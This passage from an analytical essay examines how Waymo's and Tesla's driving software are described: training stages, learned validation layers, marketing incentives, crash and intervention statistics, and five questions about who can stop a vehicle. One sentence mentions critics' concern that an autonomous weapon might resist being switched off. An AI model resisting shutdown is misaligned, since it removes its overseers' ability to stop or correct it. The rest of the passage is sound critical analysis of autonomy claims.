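Two months later, Waymo (2026) introduced a new simulator and described the Driver as "mastering complex scenarios" in virtual worlds before meeting them on the road. Somebody who read only this would probably think the car had taught itself. The earlier account credits the years of human driving. Neither account is false, but readers can easily mistake a description of one stage of training for a description of the whole system.

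Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every path the Driver proposes against the laws of physics and traffic. Waymo says the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, but also calls it "a hard backstop", which sounds like a set of fixed rules. A learned check can be useful, especially if it makes different mistakes from the Driver, but it can't offer the same assurance as a rule that an inspector can read.

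### Why people choose one word over another

Some of the confusion is convenient for sellers. In *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026), Tesla celebrates an owner's drive of over 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina with "zero interventions". Its October release notes warn owners that the same product "does not make your vehicle autonomous" and tell them to stay attentive. The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" stresses both autonomy, which helps sell the software, and supervision, which keeps responsibility with the driver.

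Waymo has no driver to rely on, so it has more reason to emphasise the checks on its software. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) interpreted the company's technical account as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. The warning may well be right, but it also favours the design Waymo sells.

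Critics of autonomous weapons have the opposite incentive. Colijn and Podar were responding to a draft text at the United Nations that they thought put too much confidence in testing and human control. Their case for stricter rules looks stronger if any autonomous weapon might resist being switched off.

Officials may stress a system's autonomy or the human control over it, depending on the audience. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that the British government promoted the military advantages of autonomous systems in its defence strategies, and argued in arms talks that existing law was adequate. It also notes that one system may have several modes that need different amounts of human input. An official could therefore truthfully stress either the autonomy or the control.

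### Whether performance is all that matters

Loose language is defensible because passengers care more about how likely a car is to crash than about how it learned to drive. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. If that figure is sound, passengers don't need to know whether to call the training imitation or reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the training method is a poor guide to safety, since some very different policies failed at similar rates.

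Performance figures for supervised systems depend partly on the people supervising them. Nebot and Berrio Perez discuss Tesla's claim that cars using its supervised software travel about 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with 0.7 million for the average American driver. That is about seven times as far, but the advantage falls to 1.7 times when the comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves with modern safety features on. Both ratios measure the car and its driver together, so they don't show how safe the car would be without the driver.

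In November 2026, Tesla claimed that the latest version of FSD had cut critical interventions by drivers 25-fold. In *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Nedelea points out that the company did not share the baseline. Even with a baseline, the number would be hard to interpret. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes and an attentive driver corrects 95 of them. If drivers become complacent and correct only 50, interventions fall by almost half, but uncorrected mistakes rise from 5 to 50.

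Loose terms do little harm when people compare machines that work in the same conditions with the same oversight, but they are dangerous when somebody uses results from a supervised car to argue that it no longer needs a supervisor.

### Five questions to ask

Even a short, nontechnical description can avoid most of these confusions, but it has to answer five questions. The table applies them to Waymo's taxis, based on what the company said in 2025 and 2026.

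| Question | Waymo's taxis |
| --- | --- |
| Who chose the actions in the training data? | Human drivers at first. Waymo's own software now supplies far more of the driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to its mistakes. |
| What did the feedback judge? | The Critic looks at conduct as well as results, including safety, obedience to traffic laws, smoothness and the comfort of braking. |
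| What do people tell the system in use? | A passenger gives a destination, and the car works out how to drive there. |
| Does it still learn? | Yes, but through updates. Waymo retrains the software on data from the road and releases a new version only after safety checks. |
| Who can stop it? | The validation layer can reject a planned path, and Waymo can withhold an update. The two technical accounts don't explain which people can stop a moving car. |

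The answers would be different for Tesla's supervised software, mainly because a driver can take over at any moment. Tesla and Waymo train their software in fairly similar ways, since both have used recordings of human drivers and reinforcement learning. Waymo gives a fair amount of information about training but much less about who can intervene on the road, so a city deciding whether to admit its taxis would need to ask about that separately.
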